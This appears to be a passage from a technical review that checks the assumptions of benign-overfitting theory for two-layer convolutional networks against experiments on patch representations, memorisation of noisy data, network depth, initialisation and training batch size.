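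*A Patch is More Than a Token* (2026) reports even lower numbers, with an effective rank of 2.0 to 2.5, for vision models whose patch representations have 384 to 1,280 values. This describes how the representation of a single patch varies, so it doesn't show how much different patches overlap.

These measurements suggest that near-perpendicular noise is unlikely in deeper layers too, although none of them separates patches that matter for the label from those that don't. The model also assumes noise that is symmetric around zero, whereas the outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so no two of them can have a negative inner product unless a later step recentres them. Finally, the theorems assume a fixed signal vector and fixed noise patches. Liang and colleagues point out that the outputs of deeper layers change during training, and they leave that case to future work.

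Another way to test the model is to add its kind of noise to real data. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) added 500 images of Gaussian noise with random labels to CIFAR-10 and made a ResNet-20 memorise them. It then kept only the part of the first layer's weights along the directions to which the network's output was most sensitive. With about 45 directions kept, accuracy was at its peak on ordinary photographs but only about 30% on the memorised noise.

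So this layer held general features in different directions from much of what the network needed for the memorised noise, as the signal-noise decomposition would suggest. However, ordinary photographs made up 99% of the training set, so the most sensitive directions would tend to be the ones used for photographs anyway. The noise also filled whole images, so no input contained both a signal patch and a noise patch.

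### Other departures from practice

Most of the theorems fix the second layer, while practical networks train every layer. Shang and colleagues prove that benign overfitting can also occur when the second layer is trained. Beaglehole and colleagues studied larger networks, including AlexNet and various ResNets trained on ImageNet. In each layer, they compared the directions that the filters weight most heavily with the directions in a patch that most affect the output. The correlation was above 0.9 in every layer of AlexNet and of VGG13, another convolutional network. This is some evidence that training aligns filters with whatever affects the output, but it doesn't show that the filters have learned the signal, because a memorised noise patch also affects the output on its own training example.

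The restriction to one hidden layer seems to matter more. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) trained several convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 with some labels wrong. The larger deep networks still performed well on test images as they came to fit the wrong labels, while a network with one hidden layer remained less accurate, even though both of its layers were trained. Deep networks can thus overfit with little harm, as the theory for plain ReLU would suggest, but results from a two-layer network may understate how well deep networks tolerate overfitting.

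Small starting weights are less of a problem. Beaglehole and colleagues trained a deep convolutional network called SimpleNet with a σ_0 of 0.0001 in its convolutional layers and still reached high accuracy on five image data sets.

There is little evidence on full-batch training. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their image networks using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Liang and colleagues used full-batch gradient descent, but only on two-layer networks. Changing the batch size can reverse the outcome for Adam in the patch model, but none of these experiments compares batch sizes for gradient descent on the same images and network.
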